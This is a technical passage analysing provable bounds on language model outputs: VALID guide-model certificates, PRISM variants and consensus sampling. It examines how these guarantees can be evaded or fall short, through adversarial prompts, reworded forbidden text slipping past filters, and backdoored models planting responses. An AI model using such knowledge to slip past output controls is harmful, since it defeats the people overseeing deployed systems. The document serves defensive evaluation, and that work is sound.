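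The deployer should also test legitimate responses from a source that the guide wasn't trained on. Emde and colleagues did this with the medical questions in MMLU, an exam benchmark. The guide's likelihoods for most correct answers overlapped with those for PubMedQA, but a long tail reached into the range of the forbidden responses. Accepting the answers in this tail would require a threshold so high that the certificate becomes meaningless. Emde and colleagues expect that training the guide on exam-style questions would help considerably, but haven't tested this.

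## Setting the threshold and measuring lost answers

Lowering VALID's rejection threshold k tightens every bound but also makes the system withhold more legitimate answers. An operator can choose k to meet a target for either the certificate or the number of lost answers, and must then accept the resulting value of the other.

### Starting from the lost answers

The operator can choose the threshold k from the false rejection rate they will tolerate. They collect legitimate prompts, let the base model answer them and compute the log ratio per token for each response. With 1,000 responses and a tolerated rate of 10%, k is the 900th smallest ratio, so a single attempt rejects the 100 responses with higher ratios. The operator then computes 2^(kN) × T × G(y) for every response in a test set of forbidden responses, and the largest result is the domain certificate.

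The rate on future questions won't be exactly 10%, since sampling error alone can move it by about two percentage points either way. Using the 901st value instead of the 900th adds a conformal guarantee that the check rejects a new legitimate response from the same distribution with probability at most 10%. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (2025) describes a similar calibration for models that should decline questions they can't answer. The error rate on answerable questions is fixed in advance, and the system rejects the items it labels unanswerable.

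Forbidden responses play no part in this choice of k, so with a poor guide the certificate can turn out to be useless.

### Starting from the certificate

Emde and colleagues expect most operators to begin with the risk they can tolerate. In their example, a service handles ten requests per second and can accept one forbidden response per year. That is one in about 315 million requests, or 3 × 10⁻⁹, and they suggest a certificate of about 10⁻⁹. The certificate limits the rate of each forbidden response separately, so the total rate can be higher.

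The operator then has to find values of k and T that satisfy this equation:

max over y in D_F of [k × N_y + log₂ T + log₂ G(y)] = log₂ ε

D_F is the test set of forbidden responses, N_y is the number of tokens in y, and the expression in brackets is the logarithm of VALID's bound on y. One equation can't determine two unknowns, so the operator picks T first. Each forbidden response then allows a threshold of at most

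k_y = (log₂ ε − log₂ T − log₂ G(y)) / N_y

and the system has to use the smallest of these values.

The table applies this to three invented forbidden responses, with one attempt.

| Response | Tokens | log₂ G(y) | Largest k for ε = 1 | Largest k for ε = 10⁻⁵ | Largest k for ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −50 | 5.00 | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| B | 20 | −110 | 5.50 | 4.67 | 3.84 |
| C | 40 | −180 | 4.50 | 4.08 | 3.67 |
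| Threshold for the system | | | 4.50 | 3.34 | 1.68 |

At ε = 1, response C sets the threshold because the guide gives its tokens the highest average probability. At the two stricter levels, response A sets it because A is shorter, and making ε ten times smaller lowers k_y by 3.32 / N_y, which is 0.33 for A but 0.08 for C. With k = 3.34, the bound on A is exactly 10⁻⁵, while the bounds on B and C are about 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁴.

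A single short response can therefore determine how many legitimate answers the system loses. Suppose the operator adds a five-token response with log₂ G(y) = −25, which gives it the same average log-probability per token as A under the guide. The threshold for ε = 10⁻⁵ falls from 3.34 to 1.68. For ε = 10⁻¹⁰ it becomes −1.64, so the system would release a response only if the base model assigned it a much lower probability than the guide did, and few legitimate answers would pass. In the medical experiments, Emde's team mostly applied the method to responses of at least ten tokens. Excluding shorter responses affects the certificate as well as the clarity of the labels.

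### The threshold that separates the domains best

A third possibility is to choose k for its accuracy as a detector. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, measures this accuracy:

J = share of forbidden responses rejected − share of legitimate responses rejected

J is 1 if the check makes no mistakes and 0 if it rejects both kinds of response at the same rate. An operator can compute J for many values of k and keep the k with the highest J.

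J depends only on whether each response falls above or below the threshold, whereas the certificate depends on the value of k. In the earlier worked example, the log ratio was 1 bit per token for the in-domain response and 3.32 for the forbidden one. Any k from 1 to just below 3.32 separates them perfectly and gives J = 1. But the bound on the 20-token forbidden response is about 10⁻²² with k = 3 and 10⁻³⁴ with k = 1.

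The constriction ratio shows the same effect on real data. Let r be a response's log ratio per token under the test prompt. Dividing the base model's probability by VALID's bound and taking the logarithm gives

log₂ CR = N × (r − k) − log₂ T

With one attempt, this quantity is positive exactly when the check rejects the response. Its size is the response's distance above the threshold multiplied by the response's length.

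In the medical experiment, Emde and colleagues found that J was highest at k = 5.35, where the check rejected 99% of forbidden responses and 1% of legitimate ones. At that threshold, the median constriction ratio for forbidden responses was 10¹⁹. Lowering k until the check rejected 10% of legitimate responses raised the median to about 10²⁴, but made the detector less accurate.

J also gives equal weight to both error rates. An operator who loses little from an abstention but a great deal from a forbidden response has no reason to treat them equally.

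### Extra attempts

With five attempts instead of one, the operator in the example with responses A, B and C would have to lower k from 3.34 to 3.11 to keep the certificate at 10⁻⁵.

Emde and colleagues tested one to five attempts in the medical setup. For thresholds above 2, five attempts roughly halved the false rejection rate, while the certificate hardly changed.

Halving is useful, but the reduction would be far larger if every legitimate question had the same chance of rejection. For example, the rate would fall from 10% to 5% if the check always rejected the answers to 5% of questions and rejected 5.3% of draws for the rest. The measurements therefore suggest that many of the lost answers belong to questions whose answers the check almost always rejects. Recovering them requires a better guide or a higher k.

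Off-topic prompts get extra attempts too. If the check passes 1% of the responses to such a prompt, five attempts raise the chance of releasing a response to 4.9%. Emde's team tested how repeated sampling affects false rejections and the certificate, but not how it affects the chance of answering off-topic prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also found that extra attempts reduced false rejections but had little effect on the bound. They recommend making T as large as response time allows. That advice is reasonable for an operator who needs only the certificate. An operator who also wants few forbidden responses in ordinary use should measure how many pass at the chosen T, then compare several pairs of k and T that give the same ε.

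### Results in three domains

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in the three domains for which they had trained guides. The base model was Gemma 2 for Shakespeare and computer-science news, and Llama 3 for medical questions. In the Shakespeare and news tests, the prompt was the first 128 tokens of a passage and the response was the next 128. For medicine, the legitimate test data were 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, and the forbidden responses came from SQuAD.

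The first test used the responses in the datasets, with k set to reject 10% of legitimate ones. In all three domains, 95% of the forbidden responses had certified bounds below 10⁻¹⁰. For the two domains with 128-token responses, this alone is weak evidence, because a model that gave every token a probability of 0.1 would give such a response a probability of 10⁻¹²⁸ without any check.

The constriction ratio is more informative because it compares the bound with the base model's probability for the same response. In the medical setup, the median ratio was 10²⁴ and 99% of forbidden responses had a ratio above 10⁶. The medians for Shakespeare and news were higher. In these two domains, the ratio was largest for the forbidden responses the base model was most likely to write, which are the ones an operator most needs to constrain.

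These ratios probably understate the improvement under attack. The correct comparison would use the highest probability the base model gives the response under any prompt. Nobody can compute that maximum, so Emde's team used the probability under the ordinary prompt from the dataset, which can be far lower.

The domain certificate is much weaker than these medians because it depends on the worst response in the test set. With one attempt, the medical chatbot had to reject 15% of legitimate responses to achieve a certificate of 10⁻⁵. At the 10% rejection rate used for the other results, the certificate must therefore have been looser than 10⁻⁵, even though 95% of the individual bounds were below 10⁻¹⁰. Even 10⁻⁵ is 10,000 times looser than the 10⁻⁹ in the example of the service with ten requests per second.

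### Responses the base model generates

Emde and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with responses that the base model generated. The table shows the base-10 logarithm of the constriction ratio for responses to forbidden prompts, using the largest guide.

| False rejection rate | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −449 | −54 | 6 |
| 1% | −198 | −10 | 43 |
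| 5% | −42 | 18 | 162 |
| 10% | −8 | 33 | 229 |
| 20% | 3 | 50 | 302 |
| 50% | 15 | 89 | 477 |

A negative value means the check accepted the response. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the median is negative, so at least half of the generated responses to forbidden prompts passed. With dataset responses, the check rejected 99% of forbidden responses at the same false rejection rate. Even when the check rejected 10% of legitimate answers, at least one in ten generated responses to forbidden prompts still passed.

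Some of these accepted responses may be harmless. The experiment classifies a response by its prompt, so a vague reply to a geography question, or a refusal to answer one, counts as forbidden.

Emde's team describe the results for generated responses as in line with those for dataset responses, and report that the best separation came with a median ratio of 10⁴⁰. According to the table, that corresponds to a false rejection rate between 10% and 20%, compared with 1% for dataset responses. The domain certificate also seems to bring more false rejections for generated responses. On the plot of the false rejection rate against ε, the lowest label on the vertical axis is 40%, so the rate appears to stay well above the 15% they highlight, even for the loosest meaningful certificates.

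### Comparing constriction ratios between papers

Emde and colleagues report constriction ratios as base-10 logarithms. Zhang and colleagues define the ratio without a logarithm and don't state a base, but some of their results are negative, which a ratio of two probabilities can't be.

For the VALID guide trained on 200,000 pairs, Zhang's team report a median of 155 on dataset responses, with k chosen by Youden's J. Emde's team report 19 for the same criterion. Converted to base 10, the 155 would be 68 if it were a natural logarithm or 47 if it were a base-2 logarithm. Neither is 19, so a different logarithm base can't explain the whole difference.

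Response length is a more likely cause. If a guide distinguishes each token equally well, the log ratio grows in proportion to the response length N, and the two teams tested forbidden responses of different lengths. SQuAD answers are short extracts from a passage, while Zhang's test data also include replies from ChatGPT and a Llama model, which are usually much longer. Comparing medians from different test sets therefore doesn't show which guide is better.

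Both papers write the bound with a power of 2, so k also has to be in bits, but most machine-learning software returns natural logarithms. If an operator compares natural logarithms with k = 3.7 and then calculates 2^(kN) for a 30-token response, the bound is about 10¹⁵ times too small. The operator has to either divide k by 0.693 before calculating 2^(kN) or use e^(kN) instead.

### Certified benchmarking

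A false rejection rate doesn't show whether the answers that pass are correct. Emde and colleagues therefore combine a standard accuracy test with the certificate in a score called PubMedQA@ε. Each of the benchmark's 1,000 items has some background text, a research question, a label (yes, no or maybe) and a longer written answer. The operator sets k so that the system has a domain certificate of ε, and each item then goes through two separate tests:

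1. **Correctness.** The base model receives the background and the question, and the software takes whichever of "yes", "no" and "maybe" the model considers most likely. This has to match the label.
2. **Acceptance.** The check computes the log ratio for the benchmark's longer answer, given the same prompt. The ratio per token must be at most k.

An item counts only if it passes two tests. For example, when an item asks whether Fournier's gangrene, a severe infection, is still dangerous, the base model has to choose "yes", and the check has to accept the sentence explaining that the condition remains a surgical emergency despite extensive treatment.

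The separation is necessary because a one-word answer is too short to check sensibly, and software can't easily mark a free-form explanation. But the system never has to write the answer that the check examines, so the score could stay high even if the base model's own explanations were wrong or the check rejected most of them. Extra attempts don't affect acceptance, because the written answer and its log ratio are fixed.

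The unconstrained model scored 73.4%. With a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ the score was 66.7%, and with 10⁻¹⁰ it was 47.7%. For items the base model answered correctly, the check therefore accepted about 91% of the written answers at the looser level and 65% at the stricter one. A system with a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰ can still answer medical questions correctly, as Emde and colleagues say on their project page, but it loses more than a third of its correct answers.

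VALID was also tested on medical and biological questions from MMLU, the exam benchmark, where it scored 37.1% at ε = 1 and 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. A certificate of 1 provides no guarantee, since every probability is at most 1, so the system lost many correct answers before the certificate became useful. With looser thresholds, the score reached 65% at a median constriction ratio of 10⁵. The guide was trained on PubMedQA, so the PubMedQA score measures VALID's performance when users' questions closely resemble the training data.

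### Conflicting results for VALID

Zhang and colleagues ran the PubMedQA benchmark with their own guides and with a VALID guide released by the original team. They say they followed the original setup, but their scores for VALID are far lower than those originally reported. The table shows scores as percentages.

| Guide | Tested by | No certificate | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, 200,000 pairs | Emde and colleagues | 73.4 | 66.7 | 47.7 |
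| VALID, 200,000 pairs | Zhang and colleagues | 72.5 | 31.8 | 0.4 |
| PRISM-GA | Zhang and colleagues | 72.5 | 65.5 | 45.1 |
| PRISM-NPO | Zhang and colleagues | 72.5 | 32.3 | 14.3 |
| PRISM-DPO | Zhang and colleagues | 72.5 | 28.5 | 13.2 |
| PRISM-BC | Zhang and colleagues | 72.5 | 72.4 | 72.4 |

PRISM-BC, the classifier variant, lost almost no answers at either level, though its bound uses a classifier's score instead of a probability. PRISM-GA scored about as well in this test as VALID did in the original test.

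The gap for VALID is too large to be due to chance, because sampling error on 1,000 items is about three percentage points. The scores without a certificate are nearly equal, so the two teams must have measured correctness similarly. The gap comes from how often the check accepted answers. At 10⁻⁵, it accepted the written answers to 91% of correctly answered items in the original test and 44% in the later one. At 10⁻¹⁰, the shares were 65% and under 1%.

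Different forbidden test sets could explain this, since the worst forbidden response determines k. Emde's team used only SQuAD answers. Zhang's team don't say which set they used for the benchmark, but their main test set mixes SQuAD with ChatGPT conversations and responses from a Llama model. Their other experiments show how much the choice of test set matters.

| Forbidden test set | Tested by | False rejections with VALID's larger guide |
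|---|---|---|
| Non-medical SQuAD answers | Emde and colleagues | 15% for ε = 10⁻⁵ |
| Mathematics questions disguised as medical stories | Zhang and colleagues | At least 30% for any ε up to 1 |
| Conversations from LMSYS-Chat | Zhang and colleagues | Above 50% for any ε up to 1 |

A rate above 50% would by itself lower the benchmark score to about 36% or less, which fits the reported 31.8%. Detection was also harder on the mixed set. With dataset responses and k chosen by Youden's J, the VALID guide rejected 92.4% of forbidden responses and 2.7% of legitimate ones, compared with 99% and 1% in the original experiment.

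The steep fall from 31.8% to 0.4% also suggests that the forbidden response that sets the stricter threshold was probably very short. If that response has N tokens, tightening ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ can lower k by at most 16.6 / N. For a 300-token response this is only 0.06, which could hardly remove nearly all of the remaining answers. Zhang and colleagues describe removing SQuAD answers of fewer than ten tokens but mention no such filter for the other two sources, and chatbots sometimes reply in a few words.

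The guide may also have differed. Emde and colleagues released two medical guides, one trained on the written answers in PubMedQA and one trained further on answers by Llama 3. Zhang's team refer only to the released checkpoint, without saying which of the two it was. The two guides would assign different probabilities to the benchmark's written answers, so the scores would differ even with the same forbidden set.

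It is also unclear whether the later test checked the same text. Zhang's team count an item as correct if the response passes certification and matches the true answer, but that response could be one the base model generated. Elsewhere in the paper, they generated responses with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, whereas the original paper mentions only Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. Instruction tuning usually makes a model assign higher probability to its own wording, which would raise the log ratio and lead to more rejections.

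The published evidence best supports the explanation that the forbidden test set was harder, but it can't rule out the others, and Zhang's team don't discuss the discrepancy. Running both released guides on the original SQuAD set would separate the effect of the guide from that of the test set. It would also help if both teams published k for each certificate, along with the forbidden response that determined it.

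## From a bound on one response to a bound on all forbidden responses

A domain certificate limits the probability of each forbidden response separately, but operators usually want to know how likely the chatbot is to give any of them. That depends on how many forbidden wordings there are. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts the texts that nearly match a given one. For a 50-token text and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from the original in at most two tokens. If the limit for each is 10⁻¹⁰, the limits add up to about 125, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Many of these texts contain a word that makes no sense, but the count also leaves out complete rewordings.

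### Adding up the bounds

Emde and colleagues write down the sum themselves. If ε_y is the atomic certificate for the response y, then for every prompt x:

M(F | x) = Σ (y in F) M(y | x) ≤ Σ (y in F) ε_y

M(F | x) is the probability that the system gives any forbidden response, which is the sum of the probabilities of each one. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues calculate this sum for VALID, but it follows directly from VALID's theorem.

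The simplest case is a check with a fixed threshold of K bits for the whole response, whatever its length. The bound on each response is then 2^K × T × G(y), and adding these up gives:

M(F | x) ≤ 2^K × T × G(F)

G(F) is the probability that the guide produces a forbidden response when sampled on its own, without a prompt. This bound is the one Vyas and colleagues prove for events under CP-k, except that T replaces 1 / ν(x) and the guide isn't given the prompt. If G(F) is 10⁻¹² and K is 20, the probability that one attempt produces a forbidden response is at most about 10⁻⁶ for any prompt.

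VALID's threshold grows with length, so the sum has to treat each length separately. Let F_N be the set of forbidden responses with exactly N tokens. Then:

M(F_N | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(F_N)

M(F | x) ≤ T × Σ (over N) 2^(kN) × G(F_N)

The first line is informative only if G(F_N) is below 2^(−kN) / T. With k = 2 and one attempt, the guide's total probability for all forbidden responses of a given length has to be below these values:

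| Response length | G(F_N) must be below |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 50 tokens | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 100 tokens | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶¹ |

A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but it rejects legitimate responses for being long. The whole-response budget in *Anchored Decoding* doesn't grow with length either, but it mainly limits the KL divergence, so a set-level bound would need an extra term.

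### A case where the sum reaches one

In the earlier worked example, the guide gave each out-of-domain token a probability of 0.01. With k = 2 and one attempt, the certified bound on a response of 20 such tokens is 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸. Now suppose a forbidden response can use any of several tokens at each position, and the guide gives each one a probability of 0.01.

| Alternatives per token | Forbidden responses | G(F₂₀) | Summed bound |
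|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 5 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 9.5 × 10⁻²⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.012 |
| 25 | 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 |

The domain certificate is 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ in every row. With 25 alternatives, the set-level bound gives no useful guarantee, even though the guide would generate a forbidden response less than once in a trillion attempts.

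The worst case allowed by the bound in the last row can occur. Suppose a prompt makes the base model choose evenly among the 25 alternatives, with a probability of 0.04 each. Every response then has a log ratio of exactly 2 bits per token, so the check accepts it. The system gives a forbidden response every time, but the certificate is still correct because no particular response has a probability above 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸. Base models seldom spread their probability so evenly, and neither paper reports a search for prompts that make them do so.

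The constriction ratio can be misleading in the same way. In the original example, the base model gave the out-of-domain response a probability of 10⁻²⁰, about 90 million times the certified bound. It is tempting to conclude that the system is 90 million times less likely to go off topic. That would follow if every forbidden response had at least this ratio under one and the same prompt x₀, because then:

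M(F | x) ≤ Σ (y in F) ε_y ≤ L(F | x₀) / (9 × 10⁷) ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

Twenty-five alternatives with a probability of 0.1 each would add up to 2.5, so the base model can't give all these responses a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under a single prompt. Emde and colleagues measured each test response under its own question from the dataset. A median ratio of 10²⁴ therefore describes individual responses and can't be converted into a ratio for the whole set.

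Longer responses make the sum much worse, because a forbidden response may consist mostly of permitted text. Consider 100-token responses that open with 80 tokens of ordinary medical prose and end with 20 tokens from the set with 25 alternatives. The guide nearly always writes medical prose, so it might give all such openings a combined probability close to 1. G(F₁₀₀) is then about 9 × 10⁻¹³, but an informative bound would require it to be below 6.2 × 10⁻⁶¹. With the token probabilities of the original example, the check would also accept such a response, because its average log ratio is only 1.46 bits.

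### One forbidden response a year

The service described earlier, which receives ten requests per second, could tolerate one response from the forbidden test set per year, which is a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ per request. Emde and colleagues recommend a domain certificate of about 10⁻⁹ for this service.

That recommendation is sufficient only if the test set contains at most three responses. The certificate bounds each response's probability at 10⁻⁹, so four responses together could exceed the target. If the event is producing any of 1,000 responses, a bound of 3.2 × 10⁻¹² on each is enough. The table extends the calculation to larger sets.

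| Responses that count as the event | Certificate needed for each | Most events per year with a certificate of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹² | 315 |
| 1 million | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 315,000 |
| 1.25 trillion (near matches of one 50-token text) | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ | No useful limit |

The last column gives the expected number of forbidden responses in a year if every request is as dangerous as the certificates allow. If attackers send one request in a thousand and other users never trigger a forbidden response, the expected number is a thousand times smaller. The certificates don't guarantee that other users never trigger one, so the operator would have to support that assumption with ordinary testing.

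An expected rate of one event per year also leaves a 63% chance of at least one event in a year, if the requests are independent and each has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. To reduce that chance to 1%, the operator needs a total probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ per request, which means 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for each of 1,000 forbidden responses.

Dividing the target equally is stricter than necessary when the operator has the full list of responses. Suppose one of the 1,000 responses has an atomic certificate of 10⁻⁹ and the others are all below 10⁻¹³. The certificates sum to less than 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, which meets the original target, even though the largest is about 300 times an equal share.

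The sum is often close to the maximum when a few short responses account for most of it. For the three responses A, B and C used earlier to set k, the certificates at k = 3.34 were 10⁻⁵, about 10⁻¹³ and about 10⁻¹⁴, so the sum and the maximum are almost equal. An operator who has computed every atomic certificate only has to add them up to report the sum over the test set. This sum bounds the chance of producing any response in that set, which is the event in the yearly-risk example.

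### Forbidden responses outside the test set

The sum over a test set still leaves out every forbidden response that isn't in it. The maximum has the same limitation:

max over y in D_F of ε_y ≤ max over y in F of ε_y

The certificate computed from the test set D_F is therefore a lower limit on the certificate for the whole forbidden set F. Adding forbidden responses to the test set can raise this limit but never lower it.

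Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they certify with respect to D_F and treat the result as an approximation for F. This difference is easy to miss in summaries. Their project page defines a domain-certified model as one with an upper bound on the probability of an output outside its target domain, but the 10⁻¹⁰ result on the same page applies to "a finite set of out-of-domain responses". Zhang and colleagues describe a domain certificate as a "global safety guarantee" over all forbidden outputs, which is correct for the definition but not for the numbers that either team reports.

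The false rejection rates compared earlier suggest that the gap can be very large. The rate was 15% for a certificate of 10⁻⁵ on SQuAD answers, but above 50% for any certificate up to 1 on LMSYS-Chat conversations. If the two teams used equivalent guides and legitimate test data, the threshold that certified 10⁻⁵ on SQuAD gives at least one LMSYS-Chat response a bound above 1, which a deployer who tested only on SQuAD would not have discovered.

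A finite sample can support a weaker statement, which neither paper makes. Suppose the operator chooses ε in advance, draws n forbidden responses independently from some distribution D, and sets k to the smallest of the thresholds k_y that these responses allow. A further response from D is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of n + 1 responses. The probability that its atomic certificate exceeds ε is therefore at most 1 / (n + 1). With 95% confidence, the share of D with a certificate above ε is at most:

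1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 test responses, this share is 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million test responses.

The statement depends on several conditions:

- **A relevant distribution.** D has to describe the forbidden responses that matter. General-knowledge answers from SQuAD are not a random sample of what attackers want.
- **Independent draws.** A thousand slight variations on ten texts provide much less evidence than a thousand separate texts.
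- **Correct labels.** Removing ambiguous or short responses, as in the medical experiment, changes D, so the result applies only to the responses that remain.
- **The true maximum.** Reporting the 99.99th percentile as the maximum, as they did for computer-science news, means that the certificate doesn't hold for every response in the sample.

Even if all of these conditions hold, the result limits only the share of responses with weak certificates, not how weak those certificates are. An attacker can aim for those responses. If 0.3% of the near matches of a 50-token text had weak certificates, that would be almost four billion responses.

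Sampling can help more with the set-level bound if the threshold is fixed. G(F) doesn't depend on a prompt, so the operator can sample n responses from the guide and count the forbidden ones. If there are none among three million, G(F) is below about 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. With K = 10 and one attempt, the probability of any forbidden response is then at most about 0.001 for every prompt. No attack on the base model can invalidate this result, because the sample comes from the guide and users can't influence it. Someone still has to label three million responses correctly, or use a classifier with a known error rate.

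This bound requires a very strict check. In the worked example, legitimate responses have a log ratio of 1 bit per token, so a limit of 10 bits would reject any legitimate response longer than ten tokens. VALID's own threshold is less strict, but it makes the sampling impractical. For 20-token responses with k = 2, the operator would need more than three trillion clean samples just to bring the bound below 1. Small samples give very loose bounds. When Chaudhary and colleagues drew 50 jailbreak inputs for each of ten prompts, the median certified range for a small Llama model's probability of responding safely was 0.57 to 1.00.

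### Scores that aren't probabilities

Zhang and colleagues reuse VALID's bound for PRISM-BC, their classifier variant, but don't explain how the classifier's score enters the bound. The score presumably replaces log G(y) rather than G(y), because a classifier's raw output can be negative and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined.

The atomic bound survives the change under this reading. Let S(y) be any positive number that depends only on the response. If the check accepts y only when log₂(L(y | x) / S(y)) is at most kN, then every accepted response has L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × S(y), and the rest of the proof gives:

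M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × S(y)

The proof also works for responses with a score of zero, if the check always rejects them. It does not require the scores of all responses to add up to one.

A set-level bound needs a limit on the total score of all forbidden responses. A guide model's probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 10²⁰ responses can have a guide probability of 10⁻²⁰ or more, whereas a classifier can give a score of 10⁻²⁰ to any number of responses. With a fixed threshold, the set-level bound becomes 2^K × T × S(F), where S(F) is the sum of the classifier's scores over all forbidden responses. This sum has no upper limit, and the operator can't estimate it by sampling from the classifier, because a classifier doesn't generate text.

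Even a trivial filter can achieve a perfect atomic certificate. If a filter reads only the response and always rejects a certain text, the bound for that text is exactly zero, whatever the prompt. An operator could store the whole test set and block exact matches. The system would then have a domain certificate of zero on the test set, better than any certificate from VALID, and would lose no legitimate answers except any that were in the stored set. But changing a comma in a forbidden response would get it past the filter.

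PRISM-BC is far better than such a list, because it also detected forbidden conversations from datasets it wasn't trained on. But the list helps explain why PRISM-BC's benchmark score could stay at 72.4% at certificates of both 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰. A classifier that separates the test set from legitimate answers by a wide margin can achieve extremely small bounds on the test set without rejecting more legitimate answers. The result is good evidence of accurate classification, but it doesn't bound the total probability of the forbidden responses that the classifier fails to recognise.

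A guide with true probabilities adds a limit on how many responses can have weak certificates. If an N-token response has a certificate of at least ε, then G(y) is at least ε / (2^(kN) × T). Since the guide's probabilities add up to at most 1:

Number of N-token responses with a certificate of at least ε ≤ 2^(kN) × T / ε

For 20 tokens, k = 2, one attempt and ε = 10⁻⁵, this is about 10¹⁷ responses. Gemma 2's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰⁸ sequences of 20 tokens, so almost all of them have stronger certificates, including ones that nobody thought to test. But most of those sequences are gibberish, and the 10¹⁷ responses could include many that are fluent and forbidden.

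PRISM-GA keeps this property because its guide is still a language model. Training lowers the probability of the forbidden examples, but the total probability is fixed, so the difference must go to other texts. Some of it may go to forbidden responses that the training data didn't cover. Measuring G(F) before and after training would show whether this happens, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

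### Reasons for accepting the per-response form

Emde and colleagues do not use the set-level sum because the number of forbidden responses grows exponentially with length and the forbidden set is difficult to describe precisely. They prefer the worst case because they consider it easier to estimate from a finite sample, and they point out that using a finite dataset in place of the full set is standard practice in machine learning.

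With a fixed threshold, the operator needs only the guide's total probability for the forbidden set, however many responses the set contains, and can get by without listing them. The sum becomes unmanageable mainly because VALID's threshold grows with response length, as it must for the method to accept long legitimate answers.

The forbidden set is hard to describe, but this is also a problem for a domain certificate, since someone has to decide which responses belong in the test set. The argument about finite samples is partly right. The maximum is hard to estimate because a single unseen response can change it, but the sum depends on all the unseen responses and on how many there are.

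Bounding the probability of all forbidden responses is easier in copyright protection, which Vyas and colleagues studied. Their forbidden set contains only texts substantially similar to one protected work, and they expect a model trained without that work to give the whole set a probability that shrinks exponentially with length. For a medical chatbot, the forbidden set may include almost everything people write about other subjects.

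A per-response certificate is still useful for comparing guides or thresholds on the same test set. It can also give a complete guarantee when the forbidden responses form a closed list. For example, an assistant that sends short commands to other software might have 300 exact commands it must never issue. If each has five tokens and the guide gives every token a probability of 0.01, the bound with k = 2 and one attempt is about 10⁻⁷ per command. The chance of issuing any of them is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per request, whatever the prompt.

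## Other algorithms that constrain generation

VALID compares each finished response with a guide model that is not given the prompt. Other algorithms rely on agreement among several models, on a trusted model that is given the prompt, on a learned estimate of safety, or on a list of permitted answers. Some can bound the total probability of all forbidden responses, which is difficult for VALID because its threshold grows.

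### Agreement between several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several models for an operator who doesn't know which of them to trust. They are mainly concerned with harm that nobody can see in the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image, but their theorem applies to any set of unwanted responses. The operator has m models, assumes that at least s of them are safe, and sets a maximum number of rounds, R. For a prompt x, the algorithm has these steps:

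1. Pick one of the m models at random and draw a response y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under every model, given x.
3. Release y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all m.
4. Otherwise, discard y and start again. After R rounds, abstain.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If the models assign probabilities of 4 × 10⁻²⁰, 5 × 10⁻²⁰ and 6 × 10⁻²⁰ to a response, the algorithm releases it 90% of the time. If a compromised model assigns a probability of 0.01 to a planted response and the other two each assign it 10⁻⁴⁰, the chance of release is about 3 × 10⁻³⁸.

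For every prompt x and every set of responses F, the theorem gives:

M(F | x) ≤ R × (average of p_i(F | x) over the s models with the lowest risk)

Here p_i(F | x) is the probability that model i gives a response in F. In one round, the chance of drawing and releasing y is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. This average can't exceed the average probability of y under any particular s models, including the safest ones. Summing over all responses in F and over R rounds proves the bound.

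Nobody has to list the members of F or even define it. If two of the three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a forbidden response and R is 10, the system's chance is at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does.

The inequality holds for every prompt, but its right-hand side depends on the prompt, so at least s models have to be safe on the attacker's prompt. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than m − s models, whereas a single jailbreak often works on many models at once. Lei and colleagues' disguised exam questions show the same problem for off-topic requests. If a prompt raises the risk of all three models to 50%, the bound with R = 10 is 5, which is uninformative.

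The algorithm also has to find responses on which the models agree. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all responses, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. This bound is 35% for ten rounds. Lowering it to 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the risk bound to 44 times the safe models' average risk. For free-form text, the overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially with length. Kalai and colleagues consider the method more natural for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas.

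An image experiment with consensus sampling used three sources, one of which hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would release such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never released one over 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%. The other two sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. Two independently trained models would overlap far less.

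A variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling, from *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), reduces abstentions by storing the rejected candidates. In one version, a coin flip after the last round decides whether the algorithm abstains or returns one of the stored candidates with the highest acceptance scores. The proof above doesn't cover such a response, because it failed the acceptance step. If the models don't overlap at all, every score is zero, and the algorithm ranks each candidate by its probability under the models that rate it most likely. A planted response would rank first if a compromised model gave it a probability of 1.

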